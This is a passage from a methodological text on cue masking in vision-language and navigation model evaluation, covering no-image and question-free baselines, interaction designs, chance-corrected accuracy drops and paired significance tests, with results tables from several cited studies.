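Hooker and colleagues also used random removal as a baseline when they tested three common methods for finding a picture's most important pixels. Without retraining, the methods seemed to work because removing the pixels they ranked highest quickly lowered accuracy. After retraining, removing those pixels lowered accuracy less than removing the same number at random. Cue masking could combine retraining and random removal in the same way, by training and testing one copy of a model on questions without relations and another on questions with random words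 missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to part of this argument. They argue that if removing a word changes a trained model's answer, the removal caused the change, and that how the model would have answered after different training is a question about a different model.

Hooker and colleagues present one experiment as a case for retraining, but it supports this objection. They made artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the answer, and added a shared disturbance to all 16. Removing the other twelve inputs quickly lowered the accuracy of a trained linear model, while a model retrained without them lost none. The way they constructed the data implies that the first model used the twelve inputs to estimate the disturbance and subtract it.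 The drop therefore correctly showed what that model relied on and had little to do with unfamiliarity.

Hase and colleagues nevertheless think that researchers should avoid unfamiliar inputs, for a different reason. People expect a test like this to show what a model has learned from its data, and a model has learned nothing about a symbol it has never seen. Hase and colleagues give the example of a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative. Replacing any word with [MASK] gives the same input, which never occurred in this training, so the model's response depends largely on accidents such as its random starting values. The calculated importance of every word then depends on those accidents too. Researchers can check for this problem by training several copies of a model from different starting values. If the copies do equally well on the original questions but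 masking lowers their accuracy by widely different amounts, the drops are partly due to chance.

One remedy is to train on an extra copy of each text with 50 to 95% of the tokens removed and the correct answer unchanged. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with random words missing by up to 22.9 points. The same model can then answer both complete and masked questions, whereas retraining on masked questions requires comparing two different models.

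The drawback is that the training may change what the model relies on. Training a model to label texts with 95% of the tokens missing teaches it to guess from fragments, which is the behavior cue masking is supposed to detect. Hase and colleagues also searched each text for the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. On the BoolQ dataset, the reduction they found with a random search was 24 points smaller after the special training. They attribute such differences to ordinary models being less used to gaps, but the specially trained model may also have learned to spread its reliance over more words. Gaps can also reveal answers, as placeholders can. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained classifier can use the positions of missing pixels as a cue.

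Before the special training, the method used to remove words made a large difference. Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing the same random words from texts given to two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Replacing the words with [MASK] or stopping the model from attending to them did the least harm. On movie reviews, RoBERTa lost up to 4.72 points more when the words were cut out than when it was stopped from attending to them. The worst results often came from filling the gaps with plausible words and averaging the model's predictions. This method was regularly more than 10 points below the best one, although its texts looked the most natural. A plausible word can mislead the model, for instance if "funny" replaces "dull" in a review. Repairing the grammar of a masked question carries a similar risk, since a fluent replacement may add information that the original question didn't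 contain.

### Damaging text and images by the same rule

Comparing the effect of missing words with the effect of a degraded image is harder, because there is no obvious way to damage both equally. In *The Cost of Language*, Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to make this comparison by applying the same procedure to both. Vision-language models turn both text and images into tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. Using 2,000 photographs, the researchers grouped these lists into 256 clusters for text and 256 for images, then averaged each cluster to get its centroid. They replaced each token with the nearest centroid, which keeps the token's general type but discards its details.

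They tested seven models on six tasks from BLINK, a multiple-choice benchmark of visual perception. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, with negative numbers where it rose.

| Model | Image tokens replaced | Text tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.1 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −0.9 | 29.4 |
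| LLaVA-OV-7B | 5.2 | 25.8 |
| Idefics3-8B | −1.5 | 18.9 |
| Average | 6.5 | 25.9 |

Degrading the text lowered accuracy four times as much as degrading the image. The text included the question, the instructions and the answer options, so the larger drop doesn't show that the models mostly ignore the image. A model that can't identify the question, or match each letter to its option, will fail however well it processes the image. On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, degrading the text lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 85.7% to 50.0%, the score for giving the same answer every time. When the image was degraded instead, accuracy was 85.8%.

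The stage at which the researchers replaced the tokens also matters. They replaced text tokens at the model's 12th layer and image tokens at its 16th. In an exploratory test, replacing image tokens right after the vision encoder, which first processes the picture, lowered the score by 22 points, but replacing them at layer 16 lowered it by only 2. By then, the information needed may already have moved from the image tokens to the text tokens. The gap between text and image might have been much smaller if the researchers had replaced the tokens earlier.

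Paruchuri and colleagues acknowledge that separating harmful language priors from text the task needs would require "matched-layer and matched-damage controls". Using the same number of clusters doesn't match the damage, because 256 averages may preserve most of what matters in a picture but very little of what matters in a question. For a related method of correcting answers, they did compare their edit with random changes of equal size, the same idea as matched random deletion.

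### Withholding the image or the question

The other explanation for a drop is that the model was answering from only part of the input. The usual controls withhold whole parts of it. A no-image baseline keeps the question and any answer options, while a question-free baseline keeps the image and the options. An options-only baseline withholds both the image and the question, so any accuracy above chance must come from patterns in the options.

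*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz et al., 2026) reports no-image and question-free baselines for PoVisLE, a benchmark of questions in Polish about Polish culture and language. Researchers ask each multiple-choice question once for every rotation of the options, and the model must choose the right option every time. With four options, random guessing succeeds 0.4% of the time (1 in 256).

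| Model and input | Multiple choice | Yes or no | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, complete | 62.5% | 78.7% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4, no question | 47.7% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no image | 24.0% | 52.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, complete | 61.3% | 80.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no question | 53.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no image | 4.4% | 48.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking), complete | 65.9% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
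| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking), no question | 56.0% | 51.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking), no image | 29.1% | 54.2% | 12.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 got 53.0% of the multiple-choice questions right without seeing the question. If a picture shows a particular dish and only one option names it, the question is easy to guess. With a score that high, the model has only about 8 points to lose when researchers mask one kind of word, unless the damaged question misleads it. The drop would almost certainly be small whether or not the model normally uses the word, which limits what cue masking could show on these items. On open-ended questions, the same model could lose nearly 55 points, because a picture alone doesn't show what the question is.

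Without the image, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 score well above random guessing on multiple choice, so they can sometimes tell the right answer from the wording alone. Rotating the options prevents a model from scoring by always choosing the same letter, but it does not remove language priors, since a model that prefers a certain answer will choose it in any position. Claude's much lower score could mean that it has weaker priors or that it more often declined to answer without a picture. The no-image scores might also be higher on a less carefully built benchmark. Kołos and colleagues used both baselines while writing PoVisLE and revised or removed questions that models could answer from partial input.

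A question-free baseline may still contain a lot of text. In *MUCAR*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested models on ambiguous sentences that a picture makes clear. One item gives the sentence "His brother is taller than him" and asks which side the brother is standing on. In one picture the brother is the taller man, and in another he only stands on higher ground. LLaVA-OneVision got 63.84% right with the sentence, question and picture, and 55.58% without the question. Someone who sees the sentence, two men and the options "left" and "right" can guess what the question was. But InternVL2.5 fell from 60.20% to 21.41% without the question, so one model doing well without it doesn't mean that another will.

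LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.00% without the picture. Wang and colleagues take the collapse of scores without images as a sign that the picture is essential. It is essential by design, because most of the sentences and questions appear with several pictures that have different answers. But a model that ignored the pictures and chose any sensible answer would still be right for one picture in each of those sets. A score of exactly zero therefore suggests that LLaVA-OneVision declined to answer or chose one of the confusing extra options in this version of the test, so a very low no-image score does not prove that a model has no language priors.

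The order of the answer options can also reveal the correct answer. In one test, models had to choose the number of blocks in a three-dimensional object from five options, and the correct number was always third. Gemma4-31B, an open model, got every question right without the images by choosing the third option each time. Shuffling the options prevents this and should be done before any cue masking, since a model that relies on their order can keep giving the same answers when words are removed from the question.

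### Crossing the controls

A no-image baseline shows how many questions a model can answer from the text, but it doesn't show what a particular word contributes. For that, researchers can combine cue masking with the no-image test. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, use a similar two-by-two design to study whole questions. They give the example of a question about the color of a sidewalk. The picture contains the answer, but the text strongly favors "gray" even without it. They record whether models answer correctly with and without the image and with and without the text, and fit an equation that amounts to

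log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁*v* + β₂*t* + β₃*vt*

Here *P* is the probability of a correct answer, *v* is 1 if the model receives the image and 0 otherwise, and *t* is defined the same way for the text. The last term applies only when both are present, so β₃ measures what the combination adds beyond their separate contributions. To check the method, people labeled 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks by whether they could be answered from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together.

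In cue masking, the second factor is whether the question contains the cue. Let *A* be accuracy, *Q* the original question, *Q*′ the masked question and *V* the image, with ∅ for no image. The interaction is the drop with the image minus the drop without it:

interaction = [*A*(*Q*, *V*) − *A*(*Q*′, *V*)] − [*A*(*Q*, ∅) − *A*(*Q*′, ∅)]

Suppose researchers mask a noun in one set of 100 questions, such as "banana" in "What color is the banana?", and a relation in another, such as "to the left of". These are invented results:

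| Masked cue | Image | Original | Masked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" | Present | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| "Banana" | Absent | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| "To the left of" | Present | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| "To the left of" | Absent | 30 | 30 | 0 |

An ordinary cue-masking test would use only the rows with the image and find a 30-point drop for both cues. In the no-image rows, "banana" still adds 30 points because the word suggests "yellow", so its interaction is 0. "To the left of" helps a model find the right object in the picture but not guess a color, so its interaction is 30.

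An interaction of zero shows that a language prior could explain the drop, but not that it does. Without a picture, the model has to guess, and "yellow" is a good guess for a banana. With a picture, the same model might use the word "banana" to find the fruit and then identify its color. Both strategies would usually give the same answer, so the four scores can't distinguish them. Pictures of green bananas could, because a model that uses the picture would stop answering "yellow".

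Floor effects can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the model in the first example declines to answer any question without a picture. Both of its no-image scores are then 0, so masking the cue causes no drop without the image, and the interaction rises from 0 to 30. The word "banana" now seems to guide where the model looks, although the only change is that the model refuses to guess. LLaVA-OneVision's score of 0.00% on MUCAR would have this effect with any cue. Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem when accuracy is around 50%, because it has little room to fall. It can help to tell the model to give its best guess even if the picture is missing, or to record the probability it gives to the correct answer, which can still fall when its choice is already wrong.

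The size of the interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. If masking lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% with the image and from 50% to 40% without it, the interaction in percentage points is zero. But the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 2.25 with the image (from 9 to 4) and by a factor of 1.5 without it (from 1 to about 0.67). The equation used by Zhang and colleagues works with odds, so it would give a positive interaction. Researchers should publish all four accuracies so that readers can calculate the interaction either way.

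Estimating the interaction also takes more data than estimating a single drop, because it combines the random error of four scores instead of two. In both invented examples, if the four scores vary independently, the standard error is about 9 points with 100 questions and about 3 with 1,000. Using the same questions in all four conditions usually makes the standard error somewhat smaller.

### Removing spatial cues from text, image or both

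In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) removed the same kind of cue from the text, the image or both. They studied words whose meaning depends on the speaker, such as "mine" and "this one". Each picture shows a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with objects on it. The model plays one of them and chooses from four messages, such as "I prefer mine" and "You prefer yours". The prompt states who is speaking and who is looking at the object in the green square, which shows whose preference it is. It also states who owns that object or, for "this one" and "that one", who is close to it.

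The spatial cue in the text is the phrase about the owner or the nearby person. In the image, it is the green square marking the chosen object's location. The table compares seven models' results with those of a perfect reader, who assumes that objects belong to the person beside them.

| Spatial cue | Perfect reader | Models |
|---|---|---|
| In text and image | 100% | At best 85.7% for "mine" and "yours", 70.2% for "this one" and "that one" |
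| In image only | 100% | All fell substantially for "mine" and "yours"; only GPT-4o fell clearly for "this one" and "that one" |
| In text only | 100% | Little change, or a slight rise |
| In neither | 50% | Fell further than when only the text cue was missing |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on language and use the image to refine it. The small effect of removing the visual cue is weak evidence for this, because the prompt already contained everything needed to choose the message, so even a perfect reader could have ignored the picture. A large drop is expected when both cues are removed, because even a perfect reader would then have to guess between "mine" and "yours".

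The most informative condition leaves the cue only in the image. A model that interpreted the image perfectly would lose no accuracy, so the drop for "mine" and "yours" suggests that the models have trouble either locating the object or working out that the person next to it is the owner. The smaller drops for "this one" and "that one" are harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues suggest that distance is difficult to put into words, but four of the seven models were already close to chance on that task, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

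The design is also not a clean two-by-two, because the cue was removed from the image in two different ways. The researchers put a green square around every object when removing the cue from the image alone, but used no squares when removing it from both text and image. The last two rows of the table therefore differ in the image as well as the text, and the image difference could explain part of the larger drop.

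Their no-image tests show how much depends on the way researchers withhold the picture. They tried sending no image, an empty image and an unrelated image. These are some of the accuracies for "mine" and "yours", where random guessing would give 25%:

| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
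| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o seems able to do most of the task from the text when it has no image, but none of it when it has an unrelated image, perhaps because the picture contradicts the prompt. Llama-4-Scout did best with the unrelated image. A researcher who calculated an interaction from only one of these conditions could draw a conclusion about the model that results from another would contradict, so it is worth withholding the image in at least two ways.

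## Comparing models by their accuracy drops

Suppose masking relations lowers one model's accuracy by 2 points and another's by 13. The second model may use relations more, but it may instead have started with higher accuracy, or its task may offer fewer other clues. In *Which way is 'right'?*, Hahn, Raj and Rehg compared three models that follow written directions, such as "turn left at the piano", through photographed buildings. The models move from one panoramic photograph to a neighboring one, and a run succeeds if it ends within 3 meters of the goal. The study used the R2R dataset, and people succeed 86% of the time on its test set.

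VLN-BERT and AirBert are path-ranking models. A search proposes up to 30 complete routes, and the model scores how well each one matches the instruction and selects the best. Recurrent-VLN-BERT works step by step. At each step, it receives a view of only its current surroundings and selects the next point or stops.

### Masking navigation instructions

Hahn and colleagues masked seven cue classes at test time, in buildings the models had not seen in training. The spatial class is a list of 13 words, including "left", "right", "straight" and "past". In another version, they masked nothing but swapped "left" with "right". These are the success rates:

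| Change to the instruction | VLN-BERT (path-ranking) | AirBert (path-ranking) | Recurrent-VLN-BERT (step-by-step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.90% | 66.45% | 62.75% |
| Nouns masked | 43.68% | 49.94% | 43.93% |
| Adjectives masked | 55.77% | 65.82% | 59.17% |
| Verbs masked | 55.77% | 65.94% | 58.02% |
| Objects masked | 50.40% | 57.47% | 54.63% |
| Numerals masked | 55.94% | 63.64% | 62.91% |
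| Spatial words masked | 55.64% | 64.58% | 49.64% |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 55.56% | 65.82% | 54.66% |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.07% | 66.03% | 46.70% |

The swap lowers the step-by-step model's success by 16 points. VLN-BERT's success rises by 0.17 points, or four more successful runs out of 2,349.

In Hahn and colleagues' results, masking object words lowers VLN-BERT's accuracy by 5.5 points and AirBert's by 9.0, and masking numerals lowers AirBert's by 2.8. These drops don't quite support their statement that the path-ranking models lose less than 2% for every type of masking except nouns, although most object words are also nouns. The step-by-step model does slightly better without numerals, though Hahn and colleagues describe it as losing accuracy under every type of masking.

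The contrast on spatial words is much larger than these discrepancies. It also appears in PREVALENT, a second step-by-step model, whose success rate falls from 58.02% to 50.52% without spatial words and to 47.87% after the swap. But the two kinds of model also perform different tasks. If only one of 30 complete routes passes a piano, a model choosing among them needs only the word "piano", while a step-by-step model may have to turn left before the piano comes into view.

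To check whether directions matter in R2R, Hahn and colleagues looked at whether the agent could have gone another way at each turn, and found at least one alternative at 92.87% of turns. This doesn't show whether the alternative routes pass the same objects. If they pass different ones, a model could choose among complete routes without the word "left". Hahn and colleagues suspect that path ranking makes the task too easy, and suggest treating it as a separate task with harder data. Having people choose among the same 30 routes with the spatial words masked would show how much of the contrast comes from the task.

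#### Correcting for the number of words

Nouns make up 28% of the words in R2R instructions and spatial words 13%, so masking nouns removes about twice as much text. An average instruction has 29.37 words, which gives about 8.2 nouns and 3.8 spatial words. Dividing each drop by the number of words masked gives a rough drop per word, in percentage points:

| Words masked | Number per instruction | VLN-BERT | AirBert | Recurrent-VLN-BERT |
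|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 8.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Adjectives | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Verbs | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Objects | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Numerals | 0.3 | −0.1 | 9.6 | −0.5 |
| Spatial words | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| "Left" and "right" | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

The step-by-step model loses more points in total when nouns are masked (18.8) than when spatial words are (13.1), but it loses more per spatial word than per noun. For PREVALENT, the per-word losses are almost equal, at 2.0 points per spatial word and 1.8 per noun. The path-ranking models still lose far more per noun than per spatial word, so the number of masked words doesn't explain their larger drop when nouns are masked.

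AirBert's figure for numerals is the largest in the table and the least reliable. The published share of numerals is rounded to 1%, so the true drop per numeral could be between about 6 and 19 points. AirBert extends VLN-BERT by pretraining on additional data from Airbnb listings, and it is unclear why that would make numerals so important.

The correction also treats every word in a class as equally important, but masking the last of eight nouns may do much more harm than masking the first, when seven others remain. A better comparison would mask the same number of words from each class, for example two nouns or two spatial words chosen at random from the same instruction.

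#### Training the models to use directions

Hahn and colleagues tried three ways to make VLN-BERT use more than nouns:

- Shuffling adds wrong routes to the training data, made by putting the images of the right route in a different order.
- Spatial language loss adds ten rounds of pretraining in which every spatial word is masked and the model has to predict it.
- Generated instructions add 6,000 automatically written directions with few objects, such as "Turn right, and walk one meter."

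They combined the second method with the first.

| Change to the instruction | Ordinary training | Shuffling | Shuffling and spatial language loss | Generated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.90% | 59.00% | 60.62% | 54.53% |
| Nouns masked | 43.68% | 45.76% | 43.34% | 40.27% |
| Spatial words masked | 55.64% | 57.26% | 59.00% | 54.07% |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.07% | 56.41% | 57.43% | 53.98% |
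| Whole instruction masked | 30.23% | 28.99% | 31.89% | 25.71% |

The combined method raised success by 4.7 points, and the swap now lowered it by 3.2 points. This suggests that the model had begun to use "left" and "right", though far less than the step-by-step models did. The drop from removing nouns also grew, from 12.2 to 17.3 points, so the training didn't make the model less dependent on nouns.

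Masking spatial words lowers the combined model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, about the same as with shuffling alone. The extra training may have hidden part of the effect, because it taught the model to fill in this kind of gap. The swap is the better test here because it leaves no gap to fill.

Small differences between these models are also hard to interpret. When Hahn and colleagues retrained the ordinary VLN-BERT by its published recipe, its success was 3.36 points below the published figure, a gap they attribute to different hardware and drivers. That gap is slightly larger than the 3.1-point gain from shuffling. They trained all four versions on the same devices with the same random seeds, but it would take several runs of each to show how much the results vary by chance.

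### Absolute, relative and chance-corrected drops

Models often start from different accuracies, and there are several ways to allow for this. Let *A*₀ be accuracy on the original questions, *A*₁ accuracy on the masked ones, and *g* the accuracy of guessing:

absolute drop = *A*₀ − *A*₁

relative drop = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀

chance-corrected drop = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/(*A*₀ − *g*)

*Too Big to Fool* (2024) argues for the relative drop with an example. One model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 60% to 55%. Both lose 5 points, but the first loses 6.25% of its correct answers and the second 8.33%. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) uses the same formula for models tested on damaged images.

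Reports need to make clear whether a drop is in percentage points or relative to the original score. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a robotics benchmark, gives two figures for how much the model π0.5's success rate falls when instructions for two-armed tasks are reworded, 24.0% in one passage and 63.6% in another. The first is probably in percentage points and the second relative to the original success rate, which would have been just under 40%.

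The relative drop treats gains and losses unequally. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of −700%. If the original score is 0, the relative drop is undefined. Averaging relative drops over single questions or small groups can therefore give strange results. Calculating one drop from the overall accuracies mostly avoids this problem.

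The relative drop also includes lucky guesses in the accuracy a model can lose. The chance correction is based on the same assumption as the earlier estimate of how often people guess, that a model with accuracy *A* answers a share *k* = (*A* − *g*)/(1 − *g*) of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the rest. Masking removes a share (*k*₀ − *k*₁)/*k*₀ of these correct answers. The factor 1 − *g* cancels, which leaves the chance-corrected drop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar correction for game-playing programs by subtracting the score of random play before calculating the relative change.

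The correction makes a large difference on NLVR2, where random guessing is right half the time. These are the results for LXMERT, from the experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, in which its accuracy on the original sentences was 74.5%:

| Prepositions and verbs | Accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with placeholders | 73.2% | 1.3 points | 1.7% | 5.3% |
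| Deleted | 71.9% | 2.6 points | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Deletion removes about a tenth of LXMERT's accuracy beyond guessing. This loss is still small, but it is three times as large as the relative drop.

The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. Take two invented models on a true-or-false task:

| Model | Original | Masked | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
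| Stronger | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 11.1% | 25% |
| Weaker | 66% | 58% | 8 points | 12.1% | 50% |

The stronger model loses more correct answers, but the weaker one loses half of its above-chance accuracy. Someone deciding whether a model can handle incomplete questions may care most about the accuracy that remains, which is higher for the stronger model. Someone measuring how much of a model's ability depends on the cue would use the chance-corrected drop. Using a different metric can also reverse a ranking. On the neutral questions of Shin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost less accuracy than PitVQA-Net but more F1.

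#### Choosing the guessing level

The value of *g* isn't always one divided by the number of options. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models that were given no images answered 0 to every question in one task and 3 to every question in another, and got 51% and 43% right. Researchers should therefore at least calculate the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

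A measured baseline can be much higher still. On *VMMU* (2025), a set of Vietnamese exam questions, proprietary models averaged 51.47% without the images, while random guessing would give 25.92%. Gemini-3-Pro reached 64.01%. Much of this accuracy came from knowledge and from eliminating options, so using it as *g* would subtract real ability as well as luck.

For cue masking, accuracy without the question is often a more useful baseline, because subtracting it from *A*₀ shows how much the text contributes. VLN-BERT succeeds 30.23% of the time with the whole instruction masked, and the full instruction adds 25.7 points. Masking the nouns removes 12.2 of those points, or 48%. After training with shuffling and spatial language loss, masking the nouns removes 60% of the points the instruction adds.

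Pooling several models raises the score that random guessing would reach. Ahmed and colleagues counted a question as answerable without its image if at least one of five models got it right, and 61.0% of their multiple-choice questions qualified. But 69.9% would have qualified if all five models had guessed at random. Their result for open-ended questions, 17.5%, is more informative because guessing would rarely succeed there.

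With any baseline, the corrected drop is unstable when a model's accuracy before masking is close to that baseline. If *g* is 50% and accuracy falls from 52% to 51%, the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing, but on a 100-question test this is a difference of one answer. Publishing *A*₀, *A*₁ and *g* lets readers calculate all three drops and notice such cases.

### Comparing answers question by question

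Because an accuracy drop is a net figure, it helps to sort the questions into four groups:

| | Right after masking | Wrong after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Right before masking | Stays right (*a*) | Breaks (*b*) |
| Wrong before masking | Gets repaired (*c*) | Stays wrong (*d*) |

With *n* questions, the drop is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. These two invented models, tested on 1,000 questions, have the same accuracies and the same drop:

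| Model | Stays right | Breaks | Gets repaired | Stays wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 640 | 60 | 30 | 270 | 3 points |
| Changeable | 535 | 165 | 135 | 165 | 3 points |

Masking changes the correctness of 9% of the steady model's answers and 30% of the changeable model's. The missing words evidently affect the changeable model much more, even if many of its changes cancel out in its overall accuracy.

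Real models can have large hidden changes of this kind. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) compares answers to questions asked alone with answers to the same questions when earlier questions come first. Qwen3-VL-8B got 73.0% right when the questions came alone. The earlier questions repaired 18.6% of its wrong answers and damaged 13.0% of its right ones:

net change = 0.270 × 18.6 − 0.730 × 13.0 ≈ −4.5 points

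So about 14.5% of its answers changed between right and wrong, while its accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Qwen3.5-27B repaired 25.3% and damaged 5.5%, for a net gain of 2.1 points.

McNemar's test uses only the questions that changed. If masking made no difference on average, a changed answer would be equally likely to have broken or been repaired, like a fair coin toss. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email assistants, gives the exact formula for the probability of a split at least this uneven:

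*p* = 2 × Σ C(*b* + *c*, *i*) × (1/2)^(*b*+*c*), summed over *i* from 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*

Here C(*b* + *c*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *b* + *c*, and *p* is capped at 1. For the steady model, the three-point drop has a *p* of about 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same drop has a *p* of about 0.09 for the changeable model, so it could more easily be noise.

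A bootstrap interval gives a range for the size of the drop. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and calculates the drop for that sample. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The steady model's interval would run from roughly 1 to 5 points. If researchers treated the two accuracies as coming from different questions, the interval would widen to about −1 to 7.

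The bootstrap gives *p*-values that are too small when few answers change. Suppose masking breaks five answers out of 1,000 and repairs none. The exact test gives *p* = 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06. A bootstrap sample shows no drop only if it includes none of those five questions, which happens about 0.7% of the time, so the bootstrap gives *p* ≈ 0.01. Real comparisons can easily have few changed answers. In one part of *Lost in the Request*, half of the comparisons had 18 or fewer. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such comparisons, uses the exact test when fewer than 25 answers change and an approximation otherwise.

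#### Related questions and repeated answers

Questions about the same image, or instructions for the same route, aren't fully independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related questions. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error about three times larger. R2R has about three instructions per route, so its standard error could be up to √3 (about 1.7) times larger than if the instructions were treated as independent. Researchers using a bootstrap can resample whole routes or images instead of single instructions or questions.

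Chat models add another source of noise because they may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so some answers would be broken or repaired even without masking. Asking the original questions twice would show how many of these changes to expect. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores, but advises against reducing the randomness of a model's answers just to get steadier results, since this can change the accuracy being measured.

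Hahn and colleagues didn't publish the outcome for each instruction, so a paired test isn't possible, but their totals still clearly show that the drop isn't due to chance. The step-by-step model had 377 fewer successes after the swap. Even if all 2,349 outcomes had changed, chance would typically produce a difference of about √2349, or 48. Allowing for three instructions per route raises this to 84.

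The totals are less informative about VLN-BERT. Hahn and colleagues state that changing the direction words had no effect on the path-ranking models' predictions. Four extra successes could mean that only four outcomes changed, or that 40 failures became successes and 36 successes became failures. The models could also have chosen a different wrong route in many cases without affecting the success rate. Comparing the individual routes would show whether the predictions changed.

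#### Testing the difference between two drops

Two models don't necessarily differ just because one has a significant drop and the other doesn't. Suppose one loses 3.0 points and the other 1.5, each with a standard error of 0.94. Only the first drop is significant at the usual 5% level. But the difference between the drops is 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 if the errors are independent, so the true difference could well be zero. When Cirik and colleagues kept only nouns and adjectives, CMN lost 1.8 points and CNN+LSTM-MIL lost 4.0, but the overall accuracies alone aren't enough to tell whether that gap is more than chance.

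A direct test uses all four answers to each question. Let *sᵢ* be a model's score on original question *i* and *sᵢ*′ its score on the masked version, with X and Y for the two models:

δᵢ = (*sᵢ* − *sᵢ*′) for X − (*sᵢ* − *sᵢ*′) for Y

The average of δᵢ is the difference between the two absolute drops. When answers are scored right or wrong, δᵢ ranges from −2 to 2, so McNemar's test doesn't apply. Researchers can bootstrap the questions, keeping each question's four answers together, or use a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each δᵢ and checks how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed average. For relative or chance-corrected drops, they can recalculate the whole formula in every bootstrap sample.

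One model may also be more sensitive than another to any change in wording. Subtracting each model's accuracy drop under a control, such as matched random deletion, from its drop under cue masking helps correct for this. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) used this type of control with eighteen language models. Rewriting math problems in an emotional style lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points, while ordinary paraphrases caused no such drop.

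Testing many cue classes produces false alarms. Seven classes and three models give 21 tests, and about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, reports that one fine-tuned version of a model scored 52.7%, compared with 48.5% for the original, with *p* = 0.020 on McNemar's test. The study made seven comparisons, so a simple correction would require *p* below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and the result doesn't pass.

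### Model size and newer systems

Rankings can also depend on the tasks. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four robot models on sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They replaced the object names in the instructions with random nouns, or the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, and still counted success at the original task.

| Task set | Instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
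|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Original | 98.8% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Spatial | Random nouns | 99.0% | 96.6% | 73.6% | 90.4% |
| Spatial | Unrelated sentence | 66.4% | 53.2% | 37.4% | 75.2% |
| Object | Original | 98.2% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Object | Random nouns | 96.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| Object | Unrelated sentence | 64.9% | 52.8% | 87.0% | 49.2% |
| Goal | Original | 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
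| Goal | Random nouns | 81.5% | 75.2% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| Goal | Unrelated sentence | 11.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 12.0% |

When the models are given an unrelated sentence, FastWAM has the largest drop of the four on the Spatial tasks and the smallest on the Object tasks, and the reverse is true of LingBot-VA. None of the corrections above would remove this reversal, because the models start from almost the same success rates. All four drop most on the Goal tasks, probably because these share one scene, so the robot can't tell from the scene alone which task to perform.

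A large drop also doesn't mean a model follows the instruction. An unrelated sentence lowered GR00T N1.7's success on one set of tasks by 46 points. But when Jiang and colleagues named a different object in the scene on the same set of tasks, the model completed the new task 0.5% of the time and the original one 90.9% of the time.

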